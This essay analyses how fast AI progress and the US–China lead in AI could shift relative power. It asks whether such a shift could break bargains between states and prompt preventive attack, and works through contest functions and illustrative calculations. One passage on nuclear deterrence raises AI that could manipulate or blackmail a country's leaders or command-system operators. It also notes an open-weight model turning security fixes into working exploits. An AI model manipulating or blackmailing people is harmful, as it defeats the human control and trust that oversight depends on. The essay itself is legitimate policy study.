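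The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If AI has since made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as they estimated in the spring 2026 survey, each point has raised productivity by about 9 percent. To meet the 15 percent threshold, productivity would have had to rise about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high. But they also think the benefit of each extra point is growing, so progress could become self-sustaining soon. The estimate leaves out the economic loops, which would lower the threshold, though Cunningham and colleagues expect these loops to work more slowly.

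Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might not reach the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which raise economic output. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer at once, as in much of programming and mathematics. It might therefore surpass people at improving algorithms while still lacking the data it needs for work that is harder to check. An acceleration in narrow capabilities could also be brief. For example, if the code that runs on a company's chips is already 50 percent efficient, AI can at most double its speed.

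Narrow progress could still lead to broad progress, because AI that excelled at improving algorithms might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost any kind of work. The difference between the two matters to a government because a rival could get much better cyberweapons from the same AI years before it got more factories.

### RAND's simulations

Sytsma compares two extreme futures for an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI makes human researchers more productive but never replaces people. In Agent World, AI can replace both workers and researchers, and investing in computing power adds to the AI workforce. Across 1,000 simulations, growth averages 2.0 percent a year in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World. The headline result of 3.8 percentage points of faster growth is the difference between these two futures, not between a world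 with AI and one without it, where growth would average 1.8 percent.

A few extremely fast simulations raise the averages. The median growth rate in Agent World is 4.6 percent, and the median gap between the two futures is 2.6 percentage points. By 2045, the Agent World economy is on average 3.6 times as large as the Tool World one, but at the median growth rates it would be only about 1.65 times as large.

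Twenty-year averages also don't show when the growth happens. In most simulations, Agent World begins to pull ahead of Tool World within 10 to 15 years. Its lead stays modest while AI makes up less than half of the research workforce. Where AI makes up 90 percent or more, annual growth is at least 25 percentage points higher than in Tool World by 2045. This is because new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, and only a very large AI workforce more than offsets this. In these cases, the economy would grow at a fairly ordinary pace for more than a decade and then explosively.

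Many of Agent World's inputs are guesses. The most important is the number of AI workers that a given amount of computing power can support, which varies 1,000-fold across the simulations. Sytsma labels some of the others "pure speculation". The model also assumes that AI is safe, that it can fully replace human labour, and that the transition causes no unrest or mass unemployment. These assumptions make it closer to an upper bound than a forecast, though its averages are still well below GATE's. Agent World covers a single economy, so it cannot show whether one country would outgrow the rest.

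Sytsma also estimates that if AI can start to expand its own workforce a year earlier, the median benefit is worth about 60 percent of one year's GDP, at a discount rate of 8 percent. A government that agreed to a one-year pause would give up roughly that much if Agent World were within reach, before counting any gain in safety.

### Evidence from productivity data

So far, AI's measurable effect on output has been small relative to its abilities. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and co-authors, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three years.

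The expected gain in output is a little under 0.3 percentage points a year, close to the 0.2 points that AI adds to growth in Tool World. The economist Daron Acemoglu forecasts a similarly low gain of less than 2 percent of US GDP over ten years. But executives may not notice all of AI's benefits, and GDP doesn't count some of them. A study that asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up chatbots found that the value to users is much greater than the providers' revenue.

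These figures are strong evidence against GATE's default timetable, in which growth should already be far above normal. They are weaker evidence for or against Agent World, which often looks much like Tool World at this stage. A government therefore could not use weak productivity growth in 2026 to rule out very fast growth in the 2040s.

### Conservative, middle and explosive cases

The conservative case below assumes that AI keeps assisting workers rather than replacing them. This already describes programming at the leading AI companies poorly, but it could hold for much of the economy if robots or regulation lag behind. The explosive cases require automation to spread well beyond software.

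Faster growth also makes a bargain more fragile, because it puts more of the stake's value in later years. The earlier example had two evenly matched states, a five-year shift in power and a fight that would destroy a fifth of the stake. With a constant stake, the threshold for breaking the bargain was 42 points. The threshold falls to 38 points if the stake grows by 2 percent a year for 20 years and then levels off, to 32 points if it grows by 5.8 percent a year over the same period, and to 27 points if it grows by 30 percent a year for ten years.

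| Case | Annual growth | Doubling time | Source | Assumption that produces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 2.0 percent | 35 years | Sytsma, Tool World average | AI assists people but never replaces them |
| Middle | 5.8 percent | 12 years | Sytsma, Agent World average | AI can replace workers and researchers, but its workforce takes years to build up |
| Upper middle | 12 percent | 6 years | Potlogea and Ho, all three brakes on | AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, investors are cautious and displaced workers find no other work |
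| Explosive | 30 percent | 2.6 years | Potlogea and Ho, default settings | AI can do 50 to 70 percent of tasks, including physical ones, without delays in adoption |
| Explosive and accelerating | Rises without limit within six years | Keeps getting shorter | Davidson and colleagues | AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of research |

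## From a growth forecast to a change in relative power

The forecasts in the previous two sections describe how fast one leading AI project or one economy might grow. Growth that rivals share equally does not shift power between them, so whether a bargain holds also depends on the *lead*, L, the time between the leader reaching an AI capability and the follower reaching it.

### Turning a lead into a ratio

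Suppose the follower repeats the leader's path exactly, L years later. The follower's effective compute today is then the same as the leader's was L years ago, so the ratio between them equals the leader's growth over the last L years:

ratio = C(t) / C(t − L),

where C(t) is the leader's effective compute at time t. If effective compute grows by a constant factor G each year, the ratio is G^L. For a half-year lead that is the square root of G, which gives the earlier ratios of about 3.2 at today's pace and 32 if three years of progress fit into one. If ten years do, the ratio is 100,000.

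The gap narrows again if progress slows. Suppose growth jumps from tenfold a year to 1,000-fold for a single year and then returns to tenfold, perhaps because AI software is nearing its limits. With a half-year lead, the ratio between leader and follower climbs from 3.2 to 32 over the first six months, stays there for another six, and falls back to 3.2 over the six months after the leader's burst ends. The ratio is above 10 for a year in total. The leader gains a lasting advantage only if it uses that year to secure one, for instance by winning a war or crippling the follower's AI programme.

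A real follower won't repeat the leader's path exactly. One with fewer chips may take longer to achieve the same growth. If the leader grows 1,000-fold in twelve months, and the follower starts six months later and needs twenty-four, the lead grows from six months to eighteen by the time the follower reaches the same level. A follower that can copy the leader's discoveries may move faster than the leader did.

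### The American lead in late 2026

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. At tenfold annual growth, a seven-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of 3.8, a four-month lead by 2.2, and a fourteen-month lead by 15.

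In 2026 the gap seemed to shrink. The US government's AI testing centre judged in April that the newest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was about eight months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In July another Chinese company, Moonshot, announced Kimi K3, which finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the previous month, in a widely followed ranking of chatbots. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) points out that Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, but beat Anthropic's new flagship, Claude Fable 5, on only 12.

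Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the model for download on 4 November and 93 days by 3 December, because a lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. A single figure therefore depends heavily on when it is measured. Moonshot had also been selling online access since 23 October, as Willison (2026) noted at the time in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and on that date the lag was only 52 days.

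Other tests give longer lags. *Open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download and run, include the leading Chinese models. *How far behind are open models?* compared open-weight models with closed ones on 17 benchmarks. The open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. One likely reason for the difference is that developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to tests they can study.

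The lag also seems longer in hacking, which matters more to a rival government than general test scores do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months as of October 2026. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent in British and American government tests in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

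Score gaps like these are hard to interpret without knowing how fast scores are rising. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart, which could be a few weeks of progress or most of a year. For open-weight models since January 2026, Epoch AI gives the gap as both four months and 8 points on its index. Four months of tenfold annual growth in effective compute is a ratio of 2.2. If 15 points correspond to a tenfold increase in effective compute, as in the earlier conversion from the AI Futures Project's model, 8 points is a ratio of 3.4. The two ratios should match, so the difference between them gives some idea of how rough any such ratio is.

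The table shows the ratio for several leads in the range of these estimates.

| Lead | Tenfold growth a year (today) | Three years of progress in one | Ten years of progress in one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 | 3.2 | 46 |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 10 | 2,200 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 32 | 100,000 |
| 9 months | 5.6 | 180 | 32 million |

Estimates disagree over whether the lead is two months or nine. The longer lead would give an advantage a few times larger at today's pace of AI progress, but several orders of magnitude larger in a fast takeoff.

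### What shortens and lengthens the lead

Open weights limit how far any country can fall behind, since a government with enough chips can run Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro even without AI developers of its own. They do less to help China catch up with the United States. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier in early December, so Moonshot had little to gain from downloading it.

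Chinese developers can learn more from the closed models. In *distillation*, a developer puts many questions to a rival's model and trains its own on the answers, which transfers some of the rival model's skill without repeating the research that produced it. Sometimes developers can learn from just an announcement. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Davidson, gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that improved when it had more computing power to work through each question. OpenAI published a graph of this, and Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build.

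Spies or hackers could shorten the lead further by stealing a model. Theft would remove the gap in software but leave the gap in chips. If the leader has five times as many chips and software 6.4 times as efficient, the ratio is 32, and a rival that stole all the software would still face a ratio of 5. The gap would then widen again if the leader's larger stock of chips let it do research faster.

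But new American rules restrict Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their defences against distillation. Both are delaying Chinese releases such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects the interval to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new model is two months behind when it comes out, the lag just before the next release would be eight months on a six-month cycle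 and fourteen on a twelve-month cycle.

All these estimates compare released models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If American companies use a model internally for four months before releasing it and Chinese companies do so for one, the true lead is three months longer than the public one. Rivals also cannot distil a model they cannot access. During a software intelligence explosion, when the lead would matter most, companies might never sell the models doing the research, so public comparisons would then be least informative about the lead.

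### Gaps in output

A gap in output opens more slowly than a gap in effective compute. If two blocs start with equal output and one grows by 30 percent a year while the other grows by 3 percent, the first will be 3.2 times as large after five years. At today's pace, a half-year lead in effective compute gives the same ratio.

The gap between the two economies depends on how long the rival takes to follow. If the rival reaches 30 percent growth two years after the leader, the leader's economy ends up about 1.6 times as large as the rival's. Unlike the gap in effective compute, this gap remains after both economies return to ordinary growth.

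If growth keeps accelerating, the ratio never settles. In the Forethought essay, Davidson considers whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce almost all of the world's output without attacking anyone. If machine workers can build more of themselves, a larger economy may also grow faster. Davidson illustrates this with a growth rate proportional to output, which gives

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − cY0t),

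where Y0 is output at the start and c is a constant. Take two isolated economies that start at 100 and 80, and choose c so that the larger would reach infinity after 30 years. After 15 years they are at 200 and 133, a ratio of 1.5. After 27 years the ratio is 3.5, and a few months before the end it is 26. Most of the separation happens so late that a rival watching the first half would see only a modest change.

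### Trade and copying

Real economies trade, and countries that trade freely grow more like one economy. If the United States had 25 percent of world output and cut itself off, the rest of the world could outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest on its own. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

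No country makes everything it needs, however. The most advanced chips require machines from the Dutch company ASML, and a country that stopped trading would have to reinvent those machines. Davidson doubts that this dependence would prevent one country from pulling ahead. If a sudden break cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half, and an economy that doubles every year or faster would soon recover the lost output. The leading country could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get terms that preserved its lead.

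Davidson finds the spread of technology a more convincing objection. Followers can copy technologies that the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Machines are especially hard to keep secret because a buyer can take them apart. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn most by selling their services abroad. Their systems might show German workers how to use German machines to build advanced robots, which would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid much of the trade, at great cost to its own companies.

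Copying protects a follower only if it is fast enough. Suppose engineers need six months to take apart a new product and build their own version. If technology is advancing at 100 times its usual pace, the leader makes 50 years of ordinary progress in that time, and the copy is obsolete. A follower with AI nearly as good as the leader's could also copy faster. How well copying protects a follower in the physical economy may therefore depend on how far behind it is in AI.

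Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only if it makes a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely route is for the United States and its allies to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending their existing controls on AI chips.

Such a bloc would have a commitment problem of its own. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25, and no member can be sure which side of the next split it will be on. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, and that a single country would not have this problem because its government could stop a breakaway.

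The Forethought essay leaves aside whether other countries would use force to prevent this. A government that expected its share of world output to fall from a third to a hundredth might consider preventive action even if the leading country had never threatened it. In the bargaining model, its motive depends on how a smaller share of output would affect its chances of winning a war.

### The contest function

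To turn a ratio into a win probability, economists who study conflict often use a *contest function*:

p = ratio^k / (1 + ratio^k).

Gordon Tullock used this form in 1980 to study lobbyists competing for government favours, and Jack Hirshleifer later applied it to armed conflict. The *conversion exponent*, k, sets how strongly an advantage in resources affects the outcome. Written as odds, the formula is p/(1 − p) = ratio^k. A state with three times its rival's resources has odds of three to one if k is 1 and nine to one if k is 2. If k is zero, its advantage makes no difference.

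Hirshleifer treated the exponent as a property of military technology. On the western front in the First World War, trenches and machine guns meant superior numbers counted for little. In the Second World War, tanks and aircraft made superiority count for more.

The table applies the formula to a half-year lead. The values of k are illustrative.

| Pace of AI progress | Ratio | p if k = 0.1 | p if k = 0.5 | p if k = 1 |
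|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 3.2 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Three years in one | 32 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Ten years in one | 100,000 | 0.76 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

These figures assume that the two states would be evenly matched if their AI were equal. In practice one state is already ahead, and whatever its present lead is worth is already part of p0, its win probability before the shift. What matters then is the change in the ratio:

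new odds = old odds × (new ratio / old ratio)^k.

Suppose two states are evenly matched today even though one has a half-year lead, because the other has advantages elsewhere. If AI progress speeds up until the same lead gives a ratio of 32 instead of 3.2, the ratio has grown tenfold. With k at 0.5, the leader's odds rise from 1 to 3.2 and p rises from 0.5 to 0.76. Putting the full ratio of 32 into the contest function would give 0.85, but that counts today's gap twice, because the even odds already reflect it.

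The ratio form also means, by construction, that the odds stay the same when both sides grow at the same rate. Hirshleifer studied an alternative in which the odds depend on the difference between the two sides' resources. If one side has 100 units and the other 80, tenfold growth for both leaves the ratio unchanged but widens the difference from 20 units to 200, which would favour the stronger side under Hirshleifer's alternative.

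### What is known about k

No takeoff model estimates k. Models of AI research forecast effective compute or the speed of progress, growth models forecast output, and none of them represents war. An estimate from past wars would not work either, because it would relate victory to troops or money, and a tenfold advantage in effective compute is not the same as a tenfold advantage in troops or money.

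Recent history suggests that k for effective compute is currently low. The American lead over China has varied between four and fourteen months since 2023. If k were 1 and nothing else mattered, the American win probability would have been 0.68 at the shortest lead and 0.94 at the longest. It is hard to believe that the release dates of language models moved the military balance that far. With k at 0.1, the range is 0.52 to 0.57, which is more plausible. This history is a poor guide to future values of k, which could rise as armed forces come to depend on AI.

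One reason for a low k is the delay between an idea and a usable weapon. Factories need time, and Fearon, in his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that producing a weapon and teaching an army to use it also takes thousands of small decisions. People and organisations with conflicting interests make many of these decisions, and Fearon doubts that greater intelligence can remove the conflicts. He suggests that the largest military gains may go to whichever state uses AI to make its defence industry far more efficient, which depends more on its politics than on its AI.

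The delay between designing a weapon and fielding it affects the timing of a power shift as well as its size. If both sides need three years to field a new design, the gap between their forces reflects the gap in their AI three years earlier. If the leader's AI is half a year ahead, then by the time its new weapons are fielded, the follower will have spent two and a half years with AI good enough to design them, and could have used it to prepare countermeasures. Replacing an arsenal also takes time. A state that replaces a tenth of its weapons each year can upgrade only that tenth with a year's new designs, unless AI speeds up production too.

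Cyberattacks need no factories, so k is probably higher for them. Fearon thinks that if both sides could penetrate each other's military systems, neither could trust its own to work, which might discourage both from attacking. But if one side could disable its enemy's communications and targeting while protecting its own, its conventional forces could become much more powerful, at least for a while. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. A follower would not be helpless. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that Epoch AI places 6 to 7 months behind in hacking, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

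The exponent also depends on what a state is trying to do. Fearon guesses that better surveillance and targeting would favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves when they cross open ground. A rising state might then become almost impossible to invade but not much better at invading others. He thinks AI could matter more in contests over limited territory. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

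### Whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence

Fearon's view is that AI-driven growth would not let a state conquer a nuclear power. This assumes that the nuclear power could still threaten an invader's cities. To escape that threat, the leading state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against any that survived.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores almost simultaneously. If an attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 such targets, it has only a 13 percent chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9 percent per target, it would fail about one time in five. No one could rehearse the operation against a real opponent, so Fearon does not see how even very advanced AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. The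 defender can make the task harder by adding decoys. Edward Geist, a researcher whose book Fearon cites, argues that combining the data from all the necessary sensors may be beyond any computer.

Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. Missiles can change course unpredictably and travel among decoys, and a state that lost confidence in missiles could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities or hide them at sea. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself.

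There are reasons to doubt this reassurance. The 13 percent figure is calculated as if each target were a separate problem, but one flaw in a command system could disable many weapons at once. Fearon replies that states can disconnect these systems from outside networks much more rigorously than they do now, and that disabling communications would give an attacker only a short time to destroy the weapons themselves. He has no answer to AI that could manipulate or blackmail a country's leaders or the people who run its command systems, though he thinks nuclear weapons might then be a minor concern.

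Another difficulty is that the weaker state may respond too slowly. Fearon relies on it to respond to each new threat, and admits that how quickly it does so will depend on politics and organisation. A government used to planning submarines over decades could struggle if its rival's technology advanced by decades in a year. But the rival would also have to build its sensors and interceptors, and some of the weaker state's responses, such as dispersing its launchers and adding decoys, are much quicker than building a submarine.

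Fearon objects to arguments that allow AI any power consistent with the laws of physics, because they leave governments with no sensible policy except to destroy all AI research at once. This is a good reason not to plan around the most extreme cases, but a weaker reason for a declining state to ignore them, since it has to act before it knows what its rival's AI can do. Brundage, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, shares Mueller's concern that fear of a disarming strike could be enough to prompt an attack. Even if a state considers an untested first strike too risky to launch, its rival may still fear one.

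The contest function represents this dispute badly. With any k above zero, a large enough ratio brings p arbitrarily close to 1, whereas Fearon thinks a state could have almost any advantage and still be unable to conquer a well-prepared nuclear power. A simple alternative is to assign a probability to AI overcoming deterrence at all. Suppose two states are evenly matched, and a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a large lead in AI would guarantee victory and an 80 percent chance that it would change nothing. Even an unlimited lead then raises p only from 0.5 to 0.6. A government that reverses those probabilities should expect p to reach 0.9. Delaney, who thinks a lone developer of superintelligence would probably gain a decisive advantage, is closer to the second government, and Fearon is closer to the first. Agreeing on takeoff forecasts would not narrow their disagreement.

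## Doing the calculation and finding which numbers decide it

The conversion exponent, k, is too uncertain for a calculation that uses it to settle whether a bargain will break. The calculation can still show how destructive force would have to be for the bargain to survive under each set of assumptions. The result is a *cost limit*, the highest value of d at which the bargain still breaks. If force would destroy a smaller share of the stake than the limit, the declining state gains by using force now, so a higher limit means a more fragile bargain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also expresses its results as cost thresholds, but for the choice between racing to superintelligence and pausing.

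All the calculations below are illustrations. They join published bargaining conditions to published forecasts, but the results are not published findings.

### One case, line by line

Suppose one state is half a year ahead in AI while effective compute grows tenfold a year on both sides. Progress then speeds up until three years' worth happens in one. Forethought points out that three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three ChatGPT from OpenAI's o3. Assume that the two states would be evenly matched if their AI were equal, k is 0.3, the annual discount factor is 0.96, and power shifts over one year. The table uses the condition that applies under any bargaining procedure, δ^T·pT − p0 > d/(1 − d).

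| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of effective compute today | 10^0.5 | 3.16 |
| Ratio after progress speeds up | 1,000^0.5 | 31.6 |
| Leader's odds today | 3.16^0.3 | 1.41 |
| Win probability today (p0) | 1.41 / 2.41 | 0.5855 |
| Leader's odds after the shift | 31.6^0.3 | 2.82 |
| Win probability after the shift (pT) | 2.82 / 3.82 | 0.7381 |
| Left side of the condition | 0.96 × 0.7381 − 0.5855 | 0.1231 |
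| Cost limit | 0.1231 / 1.1231 | 0.11 |

The leader's chance of winning rises by about 15 percentage points, which breaks the bargain if force would destroy less than 11 percent of the stake. In the illustrative figures given earlier, sabotage destroys 5 percent and a limited war destroys 20 percent. The declining state would therefore have a motive for sabotage but not for war, provided that sabotage would settle the race rather than delay it.

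Fear of escalation could remove even that motive. Suppose, as before, that sabotage destroys 1 percent of the stake if it stays contained and 80 percent if it leads to nuclear war. The expected loss reaches the 11 percent limit when the chance of nuclear war is about 13 percent. A government would therefore have reason to act if it put that chance at 5 percent, but not if it put it at 20 percent.

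### Results for other values of k and other speeds

The next table, also an illustration, repeats the calculation for three values of k and two speeds of takeoff, with the other inputs unchanged. The results for "any procedure" assume that the declining state gets the best terms it could hope for after the shift. The other results assume that the rising state makes all the offers and keeps everything that peace saves.

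| Conversion exponent (k) | Any procedure, three years in one | Any procedure, ten years in one | Rising state makes all offers, three years in one | Rising state makes all offers, ten years in one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 percent | 17 percent | 45 percent | 83 percent |
| 0.3 | 11 percent | 26 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| 1 | 15 percent | 17 percent | 81 percent | 83 percent |

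A limited war at 20 percent is below the "any procedure" limit in only one of the six cases, the one with ten years of progress in one year and k at 0.3. Sabotage at 5 percent is below it in every case but the mildest. If the rising state can dictate terms, a limited war would be worth fighting in all six cases, but that assumption is extreme and produces very high limits. If the two states could expect to split the later surplus equally, the limit in the worked case would be 19 percent, much closer to 11 percent than to 75.

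A higher k doesn't always raise the limit, because it also makes the present lead matter more. With k at 1, the follower's half-year lag already leaves it with only a 24 percent chance of winning, so it can lose at most 24 points. With k at 0.3, its chance is still 41 percent, so it has more to lose. In the three-year case, the limit peaks at about 16 percent when k is around 0.7. It falls to 5 percent when k is 2, because if AI were that decisive, the follower would have lost most of its power before the takeoff began.

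This depends on the assumption that only AI separates the two states. If the follower's other advantages make today's contest even, it has more to lose and the limits rise. At k = 1, they rise from 15 to 27 percent in the three-year case and from 17 to 32 percent in the ten-year case. At k = 0.1, they hardly change, because the present AI lead matters so little. The present balance of power therefore needs its own estimate, especially if k is high.

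The leader can also become the declining state. Suppose its burst of progress is ending and the ratio will fall from 32 back to 3.2 within a year as the follower catches up. With k at 0.3, the leader gains from attacking first if force would destroy less than 12 percent of the stake, almost the same limit that the follower faced when the ratio was rising. After a burst of ten years' progress, the limit is 27 percent.

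RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* found a clearer difference between the two situations. It judged the probability of war low in absolute terms, but considered preventive attacks relatively more likely when a state is trying to preserve its monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to prevent a rival's. In the illustration, the change in p alone doesn't produce that difference. A difference in costs could, because a state with a large lead may be able to disable its rival's programme with less destruction than a trailing state would need to disable the leader's.

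### Which inputs matter most

The table below changes one input at a time from the worked case, where the limit is 11 percent. It uses the "any procedure" condition except in the first row. The inputs are in order of how much they change the result over the ranges shown, which are rough judgements.

| Input | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the terms after the shift | 11 percent (best terms for the declining state) | 75 percent (rising state makes all offers) |
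| Pace of progress | the bargain never breaks (today's pace continues) | 26 percent (ten years in one) |
| Change in the lead during takeoff | 2 percent (shrinks to three months) | 21 percent (grows to a year) |
| Conversion exponent (k) | 3 percent (0.1) | 16 percent (0.7) |
| Time until power shifts | 2 percent (five years) | 12 percent (six months) |
| Lead, if it stays constant | 6 percent (three months) | 16 percent (one year) |
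| Annual discount factor | 7 percent (0.90) | 13 percent (0.99) |
| Growth of the stake | 11 percent (none) | 13 percent (nearly all value arrives after the shift) |

The input with the largest effect is whether the weaker state would keep any bargaining power. This is a political question that takeoff forecasts don't cover, and the answer can move the limit from a level that rules out limited war to one that permits it. The cost of force is similarly uncertain, and better forecasts of AI progress would help most where that cost is between roughly 3 and 26 percent of the stake.

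The third row matters because a constant lead is only a simplifying assumption. If progress becomes three times as fast while the lead shrinks to a third, from six months to two, the ratio stays at 3.2 and power doesn't shift at all. Theft or distillation could shorten the lead in this way, and a shortage of chips could lengthen it, so the same forecast of AI progress is compatible with almost no shift in power or a large one.

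Changing one input at a time can also hide how inputs interact. Growth of the stake comes last in the table because a one-year shift leaves little time for discounting to protect the bargain. It matters much more over five years, when the limit is 2 percent if the stake is constant but 12 percent if the annual benefit jumps tenfold when power shifts. A long delay between invention and deployment therefore offers less protection if the economy is about to grow rapidly.

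The same amount of progress can also have a larger effect if it takes less time than the length of the lead. When three years of progress take twelve months, the follower starts its own burst when the leader is halfway through. If they take four months, which Forethought thinks is about 40 percent likely, the leader finishes before the follower starts. The ratio then peaks at about 1,500 instead of 32, and with k at 0.3 the limit is 23 percent. An annual figure can hide this difference.

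Growth in output gives results of a similar size, but over a longer period. Take the earlier example of two equal economies, one growing by 30 percent a year for five years and the other by 3 percent, which ends in a ratio of 3.2. With k at 1, p rises from 0.5 to 0.76 and the limit is 11 percent:

0.96^5 × 0.76 − 0.5 = 0.12, and 0.12 / 1.12 = 0.11.

If the stake also grew by 30 percent a year for ten years before levelling off, the limit would be 19 percent. If the stake stayed constant and the slower state matched the faster state's growth rate after two years, the limit would be 6 percent.

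An exponent of 1 may be reasonable for output, since factories make the ships and missiles that armies use, but the result depends heavily on it. With k at 0.3 and a constant stake, the five-year gap does not break a bargain, whatever the cost of force. The rise in p is too small to outweigh the benefits that the rising state could hand over during those five years.

### Averaging over uncertain forecasts

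No government will know in advance which takeoff it faces. Powell's general condition allows for this because it uses expected values. If the cost of force is the same in all scenarios, averaging p across them is enough.

Suppose a government gives a 20 percent chance to the ten-year case, 40 percent to the three-year case and 40 percent to no change in pace. With k at 0.3, the expected win probability is

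0.2 × 0.969 + 0.4 × 0.738 + 0.4 × 0.585 = 0.723,

and the limit is about 10 percent. These chances roughly follow the results of Forethought's simulations, though the match is deliberately cautious. It treats a simulation with nine years of progress in one as if it had three, and one with two and a half as if nothing had changed.

The calculation has to average p across the scenarios, not growth, because once a state is almost certain to win, a larger ratio adds almost nothing to p. The three scenarios have ratios of 100,000, 32 and 3.2, with a probability-weighted average of about 20,000. Nearly all of that average comes from the one-in-five chance of the largest ratio. Putting the average into the contest function gives a limit of 25 percent, which is too high. Averaging the years of progress instead gives 3.6 years and a limit of 14 percent, which is also too high.

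Forethought's probabilities also assume that AI can already fully automate AI research. A government that sees only an even chance of reaching that point within the year should halve the weight it gives the accelerated scenarios, which lowers the limit from 10 percent to 4 percent. Giving even odds to Fearon's view that AI will not change who would win has about the same effect. Together, the two doubts lower the limit to about 1 percent, so only very cheap sabotage would be worthwhile. Details of the takeoff model matter much less. When Forethought added the time needed to retrain AI systems, its probabilities moved by only one or two percentage points, which would change the limit by less than half a percentage point.

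The destruction caused by force may also vary between scenarios. If the ten-year case also let the leader win without any destruction, the leader could secure more by force in that case, and the averaged limit would be 12 percent instead of 10.

### When the two sides expect different things

An average describes one government's expectations, but in Powell's model both sides have the same expectations. Experts disagree about the timing. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage, in the next chapter, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. With a constant stake and the starting balance in the worked case, a shift within two years could break a bargain today, but a shift 15 years away could not, even if it guaranteed victory.

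Disagreement about the forecast can break a bargain that would survive if both states shared the same forecast, whichever it was. Suppose force would destroy 20 percent of the stake, which is above the limit in the worked case, and both states expect to split the later surplus equally. The declining state expects the three-year case, so it needs about 86 percent of this year's benefits to make up for its weaker position later. The rising state expects no acceleration, so it thinks 43 percent is a fair share for the declining state. It could give up the difference but sees no reason to. This is closer to Fearon's problem of private information than to a pure commitment problem, and better evidence about AI progress could solve it.

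It is hard to find out what leaders expect. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* explains that statistical tests of the theory need a measure of leaders' expectations about future power, not just of observed power. For AI, expectations may lag behind the evidence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. That could lead them to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI, but also make preventive war less likely.

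Drawing on RAND's research on preventive attack, Clark (2025) asks in *Import AI 430* whether people who work on AI policy should explain the potential of powerful AI to leaders or mostly keep quiet, if leaders' belief in it makes war more likely. Clark says most people would immediately answer that governments should know, but does not think this settles the matter.

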